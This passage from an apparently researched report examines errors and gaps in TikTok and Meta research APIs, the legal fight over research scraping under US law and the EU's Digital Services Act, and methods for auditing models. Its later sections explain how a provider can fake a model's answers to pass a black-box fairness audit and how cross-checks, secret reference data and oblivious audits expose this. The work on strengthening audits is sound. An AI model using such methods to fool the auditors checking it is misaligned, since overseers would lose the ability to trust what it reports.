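Facebook made the emergency changes for an obvious reason unrelated to the study, and one of the critics, Przemyslaw Grabowicz, applauded the company for them, Courthouse News reported. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, cite both this study and the Social Science One error to motivate a formal test for platforms that deceive auditors, but neither case shows deception. The critics did identify a weakness that a less honest company could exploit. Although Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm. A dated log of major changes would have let the researchers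 separate the weeks before the election from the weeks after it.

### TikTok's missing views and videos

TikTok opened its research API to Europe in July 2023. Its main reason was probably the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data.

An early study, *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024), received 577,517 videos when its requests should have returned more than a million. According to TikTok's documentation, deleted and private videos could cause such a shortfall. The study accepted this explanation and treated the shortfall as a sign of how much content had become unavailable on TikTok.

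The API also returned wrong figures for videos it did supply. Darius and colleagues collected posts from about 400 political parties around the European Parliament elections of June 2024 and noticed that some of the TikTok figures looked odd (*Researcher Data Access Under the DSA*, 2024). They checked with a scraper and found that the API reported far too few views and shares. It also added comments and saves together, and stopped listing an account's followers after about 3,000.

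In *Beyond the margin of error*, Pearson, Silver and colleagues (2025) found the same problem more systematically. Two teams with separate access compared the API with TikTok's website, one for videos about tobacco and the other for videos about elections. In data collected before July 2024, the API's view counts were regularly lower by several orders of magnitude, so a video with a million views might appear to have ten thousand or fewer. Likes, shares and comments were also wrong, and some public videos were missing.

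The low view counts seem to have been an error, although they could suit a platform that critics accuse of spreading harmful videos. Anyone could have spotted the fault by looking at the number under a video, and TikTok had repaired the counts by July 2024, after researchers reported the problem. The error would still have damaged any study that measured the reach of campaign videos in the months before the vote, and Darius advised researchers to collect that data again. In *Harnessing big data hindered by bias*, Bai and Gu (2026) compared 6,373 videos and also found lower view counts through the API than by manual collection.

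The videos were still missing after the repair. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues asked the API for information on about 260,000 videos listed in data that TikTok users had donated. It returned nothing for 70,239. The team then scraped TikTok's website and found that only about 36% of these were gone or private. Most of the rest were still public, so researchers can't assume a video is gone just because the API doesn't return it.

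Part of the problem was a bug that sometimes occurred when the team requested videos in batches of 100. If some videos in a batch were no longer public, the API could fail to return others that were still public. The team recovered 12,373 videos by requesting the missing ones again, first in new batches and then one by one. The API allowed only 1,000 requests a day, so checking the remainder twice would have taken about 64 days. In the end, about one in eight of the donated videos was public but unavailable through the API.

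Some of the remaining gaps seem to follow rules. The API returned no videos from creators registered in Canada. The documentation mentions this exclusion in one place and contradicts it in another. The API also returned none of the almost 10,000 ads the team identified and none of TikTok's own announcements, including a video with more than 30 million views in which the chief executive responded to the American bill to ban the app. The team found no explanation for about a fifth of the 70,239 videos.

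A second test did not depend on donated data. The team took 339 creators from TikTok's German feed in May 2025 and requested ten videos from each through the API, all at least three days old. The API returned all ten for 69% of the creators and none for 1.5%, including the newspaper The Sun, which has 30 million followers. TikTok agreed to discuss the findings but had given no public explanation when the team published them. Anyone could watch all of these videos on TikTok, but leaving ads and TikTok's own political messages out of the API prevents researchers from studying them in bulk. Without an explanation, nobody can say whether TikTok intended that.

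Scrapers can also be wrong. *WhichTok?* (2026) compared the API with two scrapers and found systematic differences in what each returned. When results differ, a researcher may have to check some of the videos by hand to see which source is correct.

*Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* (Coelho, Barthelemess and Geissler, 2024) reports that repeated server errors made some periods impossible to study. The Kempelen Institute, whose TikTok bots were banned twenty times, describes its own application for the API in *When Research APIs Close the Door*. After a long wait, it got access to a more limited tool, and the login did not work at first.

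TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment requires researchers to run their analysis on TikTok's system. According to Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, TikTok can monitor all their work, and its employees check the larger queries before researchers see any results. This oversight may protect users' privacy, but it also lets TikTok see what an auditor is investigating before the auditor has an answer.

### Meta's follower thresholds and deleted posts

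Bekavac and Mayer found that official tools left out up to half of what test accounts saw. The half refers to Instagram, where 49% of the posts came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. For much of the study, the Meta Content Library gave full access only to accounts above that threshold. Meta lowered it to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later, which would exclude only 2.5% of the same posts. The original limit was Meta's policy, and the figure of one half is now out of date.

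Bekavac and Mayer could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts through the API. By early March 2025, when they began querying it, 23% of the posts had already disappeared from public view, which could explain almost the whole gap. Political posts disappeared more often, with only 54% still online compared with 79% of the others. These figures come from a single test account that mainly watched political videos, so they may not hold for other feeds.

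TikTok's terms make the loss permanent by requiring researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything the API no longer returns. Meta sends out lists of posts to delete. These requirements protect people who change their minds about a post, but they also remove posts that the platform took down for breaking its rules, which researchers studying harmful content would most want to see. Bekavac and Mayer could measure the loss because their test accounts had saved each post when it appeared.

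The tools also leave out information about posts they do supply. Instagram sent the browser 236 pieces of data about one post, while Meta's research API provided 100. Judging by their names, the missing items include content warnings, fact-checking notes and signs that Instagram had limited a post's spread. Without those signs, a researcher can see that few people viewed a post but can't tell whether Instagram limited its spread.

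### The loss of Twitter's API and CrowdTangle

Researchers have lost two of the official tools they used most. Twitter withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

CrowdTangle had caused arguments before. After the researcher Jonathan Albright used it to study Russian propaganda pages, Facebook announced that it had "fixed a bug" in the tool, and nobody else could repeat his work, according to an article from Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre. The timing looks suspicious, but the study may have drawn Facebook's attention to a real bug.

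The evidence of motive for the closure is better. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle*, written in 2022, cites reports that executives had tired of the bad publicity the tool produced. The journalist Kevin Roose had used it to show that posts by far-right commentators were among those with the most engagement on Facebook. Executives preferred figures on how many people saw a post, which outsiders couldn't check. Engagement figures can mislead, since a post can attract many comments from a small audience, but Facebook could have published both sets of figures. It stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in January 2022, citing a staff shortage, and left the tool without updates for more than a year. It reportedly began closing CrowdTangle that February and paused while the EU negotiated the DSA. AlgorithmWatch had its own dispute with Facebook, but most of these details come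 from reporting by Bloomberg and The New York Times.

In September 2026 a British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data, as Gardener (2026) reports in *Final report*. It recommended clearer legal guidance for scraping in the public interest, common standards for data donation, and an independent body, set up by law, to manage access to data that platforms hold. It also wanted platforms to keep offering APIs, particularly for research that needs real-time data. Boutopoulou, lead author of the taskforce's report, argues that these routes complement each other because each reaches data the others can't.

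Official data and independently collected data could also be used to check each other. The new British body would still depend on platforms for complete data, as Social Science One did. After TikTok's errors in 2024, Darius proposed that an independent organisation test the data platforms supply to researchers. The British body could do this if it also had scraped and donated data for comparison.

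## The legal fight over scraping, from US courts to the EU's fine on X

Researchers who scrape a platform to check its official data usually break its terms of service, the contract users accept when they open an account. Most large platforms ban automated collection and fake accounts in these terms. When bot detection catches an auditor, the platform also gets evidence of a breach, often including an account name and a network address, which it can use in a warning letter or a lawsuit. Auditors who publish a careful description of their method provide much the same evidence.

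### Fake accounts and American computer-crime law

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access". Prosecutors and companies could argue that a website authorises only visitors who obey its terms. On that reading, a researcher who opened a fake account committed a crime.

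A group of academics sued the US government in 2016 to remove this threat. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, wanted to create fake job seekers and fake employers on recruitment sites to test for discrimination by race or sex. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington held that breaking a public website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. He reasoned that a contrary ruling would let every website owner decide what counts as a crime. He then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had to fear prosecution. A district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court ruled on the case.

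The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. Under the ruling, people exceed authorised access only if they enter files or databases that are off limits to them. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can put something off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

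Lower courts have treated public pages and pages behind a login differently. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that scraping pages anyone can read probably doesn't break the Act, even after the site has told the scraper to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court ruled against a company that collected data from behind Facebook's login with users' permission and continued after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. NYU's extension also worked inside volunteers' accounts, so the letter Facebook sent the extension's developers in 2020 was a serious threat. It is unclear whether the court would decide *Power Ventures* the same way after *Van Buren*.

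In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone had broken a website's terms. Its examples included creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites, as Mislove and Wilson had planned to do. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and the department can change it.

### Contract claims and X's suit against a critic

Contract law is now probably the larger risk for American auditors. Later in 2022, after hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit, a district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms by scraping and using fake profiles. hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and an order to stop.

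A scraper that never logs in may escape such a claim. In January 2024, a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from copying public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. Meta dropped the rest of the case the next month. But the ruling helps little with audits of personalised feeds, because auditors have to accept the terms to set up the test accounts they need.

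In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. One report named the tool the Center had used to scrape tweets, so X could learn of the scraping without bot detection. X also complained that the Center had used another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a commercial service for analysing social media. X demanded tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost.

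Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024. He found that X had lost the money because advertisers reacted to what the Center published, and concluded that X was trying to punish the Center for its speech. He dismissed the state-law claims under a California statute against lawsuits that aim to silence critics, and the hacking claim because X had not described the kind of loss the Act covers, such as harm to its computers. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit in 2024.

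Breyer did not rule that the Center was free to scrape X. A platform that sued only for the cost of serving a scraper's requests would avoid the main weakness in X's case, but would win much less money. The Center still had to defend itself for almost eight months before it won, which many research groups could not afford. AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram study for that reason, without going to court.

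### Two routes to data under Article 40

EU law, unlike American law, gives researchers a right to data. Article 40 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers research on "systemic risks", meaning harm that a service may do across society, for example by spreading illegal content or distorting elections. The article has separate rules for public and non-public data.

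| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Independent researchers who can protect the data, with or without an institution | Researchers with an institution, vetted by a national regulator |
| Who handles the request | The platform | The regulator, which sends the request to the platform |
| In effect since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

The vetted route could give outsiders records that no scraper can reach, such as what a recommender showed to millions of people. A platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have the data, or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides how the platform must provide access, including the technical and legal arrangements, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. The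 European Commission tested the procedure beforehand with several national regulators and a group of researchers, according to *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*.

AlgorithmWatch is one of the first to use this route. It is investigating whether Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above search results, take readers away from news sites, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Google holds the most complete data on this, and its engineers will presumably know what AlgorithmWatch wants to find out before they prepare the files. However, news sites keep their own records of visitors from Google, so AlgorithmWatch could check part of what Google supplies.

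### The €120 million fine

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) was the first to find a platform in breach of the DSA. The Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches. One concerned X's blue checkmark, which looked like proof of identity although anyone could buy it. The other two concerned X's ad library and its treatment of researchers.

X's ad repository was opaque and unreliable, as Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. Some of its information was also wrong, according to Bellissens (2026) in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In its announcement, the Commission criticized the repository for long delays and missing details, including an ad's content and topic and the legal entity that paid for it. Auditors need the content to look for scams and the payer's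 identity to connect several accounts to one advertiser.

Researcher access accounted for €40 million, a third of the fine, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). The paper analyzes the text of the decision, which Republicans in the US House of Representatives had published that January as evidence of European censorship. Neither writer is neutral, since Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had failed to get data from X, and Seiling runs a project that collects researchers' experiences of applying for data.

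For five months after the right to public data took effect, X had no procedure for applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees handled them part-time. It often took more than a month to answer applicants but gave them two weeks to reply to its questions.

X also read the law narrowly, turning away researchers outside the EU and requiring projects to concern European risks "directly and exclusively". The Commission rejected both conditions. A researcher in the United States can therefore ask for posts about elections around the world if comparing them helps explain risks in the EU. The Commission also held that X could not steer researchers towards its paid API, where equivalent data cost at least $5,000 a month.

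X's terms prohibited scraping, even by researchers who met every condition in Article 40(12). The Commission called such a ban "in direct contradiction" with the law and told X to stop applying it to these researchers. The decision goes further than any of the American rulings because it is based on the researcher's right to the data, while hiQ and Bright Data showed only that a particular law or contract did not forbid what they had done.

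### X's promises and its appeal

In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct the breaches. X promised free access to public data and faster decisions on applications. It also agreed to state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data without breaking their contract, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised to add an API to the ad repository and give more information about each ad. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* adds that the repository will let users filter ads by content and targeting and see the results on the page.

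X has until about mid-January 2027 to do all this and must then submit an outside audit. The national regulators, who advise the Commission through a joint board, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission accepted it anyway, after specifying several points that X must consider.

Researchers have reason to wait for results. Samuel (2026) notes in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that none of the applications to X tracked by Seiling's project led to direct access. Refused applicants may be more likely to report their experience, and X did accept a few, at a rate of 4.7%. Both figures describe X's old procedure, so new applications in 2027 will be a better test.

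X's appeal to the EU's General Court, filed in February 2026, continues despite the plan, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). In September the American government asked to join on X's side. Its arguments, set out in the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), mostly concern jurisdiction and whether the Commission could hold Elon Musk and his other companies liable for what X did. The court could therefore annul the decision without ruling on scraping, but researchers would still lose the decision they now rely on. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that the Commission told reporters it was ready to defend its position in court. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has also asked to join the case, so that the judges hear from researchers.

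The dispute has also become diplomatic. A few weeks after the fine, the US State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner most associated with the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

### Meta, TikTok and a court in Berlin

The Commission has also pursued Meta and TikTok over research access. In October 2025 it made preliminary findings that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had burdensome procedures and tools that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can still answer. A company can also settle by making binding commitments and avoid a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*.

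TikTok resolved the separate case about its ad repository by making commitments that the Commission accepted. It promised to show each ad in full, as users see it, including the links, and to update the repository faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. These commitments would help someone checking ads on TikTok, but they don't fix the research API's failure to return public videos.

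The Commission took two years to reach its decision on X, too long for a researcher studying an election campaign. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, therefore went to a German court. It won an injunction against X, but the Berlin Regional Court lifted it in 2025 because the case was not urgent enough, as heise's *Data access for researchers* reports. The judges did accept that the group could rely on the DSA.

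The group tried again before Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026, to look for foreign interference and bot networks. This time it won before the Berlin Court of Appeal, according to Hausfeld's *Data access under the DSA*, an account by the group's lawyers. On 17 February the court ordered X to provide API access without quotas until 30 June (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The order was made for one election and does not give other researchers the same access. Peers notes that the EU's own courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA by suing a platform.

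### The privacy and security case for restrictions

Scraping copies the words and pictures of people who often never find out. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, starts from this point in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft covers private organisations that collect training data, so it doesn't apply to most audits, but leaked data can do as much harm when an auditor collected it.

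Some of the draft's safeguards would suit auditors, such as deciding in advance exactly what to collect, filtering out sensitive categories, and replacing names with codes. Auditors would find it hard to follow the EDPB's suggestion to leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping, because a company could then exempt itself from an audit by objecting.

Platforms also have a security problem, since they can't easily tell a researcher's scraper from a data broker's. Article 40(12) doesn't require researchers to belong to an institution, so there may be no university to vouch for them. If a platform admits everyone who claims to be a researcher, it will eventually admit someone who isn't. Platforms can fairly ask who is collecting the data and how they will protect it, and the Commission agrees that scrapers must meet the law's standards of security and confidentiality.

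Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) argue in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that X can't call data too sensitive for vetted researchers while selling the equivalent to anyone who pays $5,000 a month. This is a good answer to the claim that the data is confidential, but a weaker one to the privacy concern, since selling people's data doesn't make it safer to copy. X could reasonably require researchers to store posts securely, but that doesn't explain why it rejected nearly all applicants.

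Researchers still lack official guidance on how the GDPR applies to Article 40 of the DSA. On 17 September 2026 the EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which cover topics such as advertising, recommender systems and the protection of minors but have no section on researchers' access. Respondents to the draft had pointed out the gap, and the EDPB replied in its consultation report (2026) that it would address the matter separately. Until it does, a platform can still tell a small organisation that its browser extension breaks the GDPR, as Facebook told AlgorithmWatch in 2021, and the organisation will have to guess whether a regulator would agree.

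### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought an AI chatbot under the same rules by designating OpenAI's ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing the service's risks, paying for independent audits and giving researchers data.

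The designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the status of the chat function remains unclear. OpenAI has to assess risks from its search engine and "related systems", which they argue could include the chat function. If the Commission disagrees, a researcher might have a right to data on how ChatGPT selects news sources, but not on how it responds to a distressed teenager when no search is involved.

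Under the vetted route, a researcher could ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT cites each news site in answers to real users. An outsider can't work that out by asking test questions, because it depends on what users ask. A sample of real queries, with identifying details removed, would also show whether an auditor's test questions resemble them. But people tell chatbots very private things, so the privacy objection is much stronger than it is for public posts.

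The right to public data is harder to apply to ChatGPT. Posts on X already exist for many people to read, but ChatGPT writes each answer for the person who asks, so there is no public stock of answers to scrape. Researchers have to send it questions, and OpenAI's terms forbid users from extracting its output automatically. The Commission's reasoning in the X case would stop OpenAI from enforcing that ban against eligible researchers only if answers written on request count as "publicly accessible", a term the DSA does not define. The designation probably does not protect people who test OpenAI's models outside ChatGPT.

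OpenAI will also have to publish an ad repository, since it announced a few weeks before the designation that it would bring ChatGPT ads to Europe. Auditors could check the repository against ads collected from volunteers, as others did with Facebook's ad library.

### Permission to scrape and the quality of the data

Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X agreed only to end its contractual ban on scraping. X can keep its bot detection, so a researcher who is legally entitled to collect a page may still get an error message.

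On the Commission's interpretation, eligible researchers can start scraping without asking first. If X blocks them, Marsh and Seiling explain, they have to contact the company, show that they qualify, and perhaps get their network address added to a list of permitted visitors. This solves the legal problem but could create a worse scientific one, because X would then know which addresses belong to auditors and could show them a cleaner selection of posts. There is no evidence that X plans to do this, but nothing in the commitments the Commission has published forbids it, so a careful team would also collect data from volunteers whose addresses aren't on the list.

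Free use of an API doesn't guarantee complete data either. X has promised "appropriate volumes" without saying what share of its posts that means. Bekavac and Mayer compared official tools with test accounts and found that TikTok's API supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of data that TikTok sends to a browser. Default delays of up to four days meant that researchers never received Instagram Stories, which vanish after 24 hours. Meta allowed 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts could use them all up.

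Bekavac and Palmieri want the law to treat everything a platform recommends to users, and all the data it sends to their devices, as publicly accessible. That would close most of these gaps. A real user's whole feed can reveal their politics or health, so researchers would need safeguards or the user's consent. A test account's feed reveals no real person's interests, although it still contains other people's posts.

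The audit of X's plan could measure how complete the data from X's API is. Suppose X approves 95% of eligible applicants within two weeks, but its API returns only 600 of 1,000 public posts that test accounts saw in their feeds. An auditor who checks procedures would give X a good report, while one who looks up the posts would find two fifths of them missing. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, auditors under the DSA have mostly checked procedures so far, and X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round. The choice of posts also matters, because if X supplies them, it can pick ones it knows its API will return.

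## What an auditor can prove when the company knows the questions

An auditor who chooses the questions can still be misled if the company sees them before it answers. Uber recognised the people who were asking, Meta predicted what regulators would search for, and both changed the results. Computer scientists have studied mathematically how much unfairness a company could hide this way and what an auditor would need to notice it. Most of their work concerns yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, because they can count how many of these answers a company has to change.

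### The audit game

Suppose a company uses a model to decide its customers' loan applications. An auditor who can't see the model sends the company a batch of applications and gets back a yes or a no for each. The company knows which applications are the auditor's and what the auditor will calculate from the answers, and it can send back any answers it likes. Researchers call it fairwashing when a company alters its answers to hide unfair treatment.

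This is the worst case for an auditor, but it is realistic. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit.

The usual measure in these papers is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

gap = (share of group A that gets a yes) − (share of group B that gets a yes)

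Suppose the auditor sends in 200 applications from men and 200 from women, and the company's real model would approve 120 of the men and 68 of the women. The approval rates are 60% and 34%, a gap of 26 percentage points. If the auditor allows a gap of up to 25 points, the company fails. To pass, it only has to change two of the women's rejections to approvals, which raises their rate to 35%.

Each changed answer moves the gap by one divided by the size of that applicant's group. The company therefore needs at least this many changes:

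changed answers = (gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

In the example, that is 0.01 × 200 = 2. If the auditor had sent in applications from 360 men and 40 women, one change would have been enough.

A gap between men's and women's loan approval rates doesn't prove discrimination, since the men in the sample might have higher incomes. Auditors like the measure because they can calculate it without knowing which applicants deserved a loan. But this also makes it easy for a lender to fake, because approving any rejected woman narrows the gap, whether or not she could repay.

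### Why one source can't expose a consistent lie

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor who has only the company's own answers can't detect this kind of cheating. The company first works out what its real model would answer. If those answers would pass the audit, it sends them. If not, it finds a set of answers that would. Such a set must exist, because nobody would learn anything from an audit that every company fails, honest or not. The company sends that set and keeps a copy so that it can give the same answers if the auditor repeats the questions.

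An honest lender's real model could happen to give exactly those answers. The auditor would then receive identical files from the two companies, and couldn't accuse the cheat without also accusing the honest lender. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the cheat can also answer those as some honest lender would.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small models and simulated a company that sometimes reversed its model's yes-or-no answer by substituting the model's response to a different question. They trained a detector to tell these altered answers from honest ones. When it saw only the question and the yes or no, it did no better than guessing, even with 1,400 questions per model and a much larger detector.

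The detector improved when it also had data from inside the model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the raw score behind each yes or no raised its result by 0.08 on average, and the model's internal calculations raised it by about another 0.11. A company could fake those numbers too, but Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing a no to a yes. When the task was only to estimate the parity gap of a model whose answers had not been faked, asking more questions helped much more than internal access, which made little difference.

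### Reference data, public and secret

The proof assumes that the auditor has no idea which answers are plausible. In practice an auditor might have reference data, such as past loan applications labelled with the correct decision. If the company gets too many of these wrong, the auditor can suspect that it has been changing answers to close a gap.

This check doesn't work if the company knows the reference data. Suppose the auditor accepts up to 20 errors on 100 labelled applications. The company looks for answers with no more than 20 errors that also keep the gap within the tolerance. Such answers must exist, because otherwise the auditor would know in advance that no competent lender could pass and wouldn't need an audit. The company sends those answers and appears both fair and honest. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that an auditor shouldn't rely on a public dataset or a public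 model for this check, however accurate it is.

A company can mislead an auditor even more easily if it supplies the data itself. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) showed that a company could publish a skewed selection of its decisions as evidence of fairness, and that outsiders would find the skew hard to detect.

In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) examined whether statistical tests would catch a company that chose which records to hand over so as to look fair. They measured fairness by dividing the lower group's approval rate by the higher group's, a ratio for which 0.8 is a common pass mark in the United States. In one set of American income data, the true ratio was 0.67. A company that handed over a tenth of its records could raise it to 0.95 without failing any of seven tests of whether the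 sample was representative. With a fifth of the records, it could reach only 0.84, which would still pass. In another dataset, the company could raise the ratio from 0.30 to only 0.54.

Larger samples therefore leave less room for cheating, and letting the auditor pick the records is safer still. The scenario is slightly artificial, because the authority running the tests holds the full records and could calculate the true ratio from them. The scenario matters most where a regulator checks only that a sample looks representative.

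Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend that auditors collect their own labelled data and keep it secret. A company that doesn't know the labels can't tell which changes the auditor would notice, so its best plan is to close the fairness gap while changing as few of its real answers as possible. Some existing methods for making models fairer do roughly this. The researchers adapted four of them to simulate cheating, using employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities.

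The cheats could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then had the auditor flag any company that made more errors than the most accurate model they had trained, and increased the audit from 100 questions to 5,000. Undetected unfairness fell to zero in only one of the four cases they show, where the task was to tell whether the person in a photograph was smiling. Models rarely get that wrong, so the changed answers stood out. On harder tasks, models make many errors even when no one has changed their answers, and a company can hide its changes among those errors.

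Secret data can also fail when the labels are perfectly fair. If the correct decisions show no gap between men and women, a company that closes its own gap moves its answers closer to the labels, and in the researchers' mathematical model the auditor never catches the cheating.

### Checking answers against a second source

Reference data show what a good model would decide. To expose a lie, the auditor needs to know what this company's model decides for its customers. That requires a second source of evidence about the system's real behaviour, one the company doesn't control. The researchers who compared TikTok's API with its website were already checking one source against another. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test.

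Comparing two sources is difficult because they rarely match exactly. In the paper's example, the company's official audit interface has a field for the applicant's gender, but its public website asks only for a name. To compare them, the auditor guesses the gender from the last letter of the first name. Louise counts as female and Jules as male, while Noah and Romy are assigned at random. This rule, which the paper calls a proxy, is right for 94.2% of the applicants in the test, all of whom have common French names. A wrong guess counts as a mismatch even if the company is honest.

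The auditor therefore has to decide how many mismatches to excuse. If the proxy is wrong 5.8% of the time, 127 comparisons with an honest company should produce about seven mismatches. The actual number will vary by chance, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each count. An honest company would produce more than 12 mismatches less than one time in twenty, so the auditor excuses up to 12.

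The researchers tested this on a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. It gave women a favourable answer 24% as often as men, below the 80% pass mark. The simulated company changed 32% of the women's unfavourable answers to favourable ones on the audit interface, which raised the ratio to 83%. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for cross-checks caught the company 70% of the time.

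That is a good result for such a crude proxy, but a company facing a large fine might accept a 30% chance of going undetected. Detection fell to 37% when the company changed the answers of the women who had come closest to a favourable decision. More cross-checks would help, but on a fixed budget they leave fewer queries for measuring the ratio. Companies with more to hide are easier to catch. In a test on criminal-justice data, the model's ratio was close to zero, so the company had to change many answers and the auditor caught it almost every time.

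The auditor must not rely on the company's estimate of the proxy's accuracy. If the company persuaded the auditor that names predict gender only 80% of the time, the auditor would expect about 25 mismatches in 127 and would overlook a good deal of cheating. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest using a census or an independent survey instead.

The test shows that two sources differ but not why. Even where the sources should match exactly, as with posts on a social network, a discrepancy may come from an error. TikTok's API reported the wrong view counts for months, apparently because of an error that TikTok later repaired. The paper therefore goes too far when it states that any discrepancy in such cases would signal intentional manipulation.

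The test also assumes that the company's bot detection doesn't recognise the auditor on the public website. If it does, the company can give the same altered answers in both places, and the mismatches disappear. Records donated by real customers are a safer second source, because they show decisions the company made before anyone thought of using them in an audit.

An auditor who can pass for an ordinary user may not need the official interface. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose that organisations such as hospitals and employers each put their own private questions to a language model. Each organisation would share only how many questions it asked about each group and how many got a positive answer. The combined counts give the same parity gap as one large audit.

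But an auditor could be helping the company. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, a language model flagged comments about Muslims as toxic 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. Two dishonest auditors made the model look fair by inventing their counts. The researchers propose collecting the counts in rounds and giving less weight to auditors whose figures are inconsistent from round to round. With this defence, no moderately or very unfair model passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. All of this depends on the company answering the auditors' questions as it answers everyone else's, and Uber's treatment of Portland's inspectors shows that a company may not.

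### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Another approach is designed for companies that know they are being audited. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite Meta's deletions in Japan as an example of what goes wrong when a company knows the questions. In their oblivious audit, the company must answer a long list of questions and never learns which answers the auditor reads.

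The company and the auditor first agree on the list, say 2,000 loan applications. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the answers, which stops it from changing any of them later. The auditor then picks 400 at random and looks up only those, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading a database entry without revealing which one.

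The company arranges its answers in a table. The auditor sends one encrypted number for each column, a 1 for the column it wants and a 0 for every other. The company can't read these numbers, but this type of encryption lets it do arithmetic with them. It multiplies each column by its number and adds up the results. The columns multiplied by zero drop out, leaving the wanted one, still encrypted, for the auditor to decrypt. The company does the same work whichever column the auditor wants, so it can't tell from the request which one that is. Godinot and colleagues measured about 28 milliseconds per lookup in a database of 128 mebibytes and under four seconds in one of eight gibibytes, so lookup time isn't a serious obstacle.

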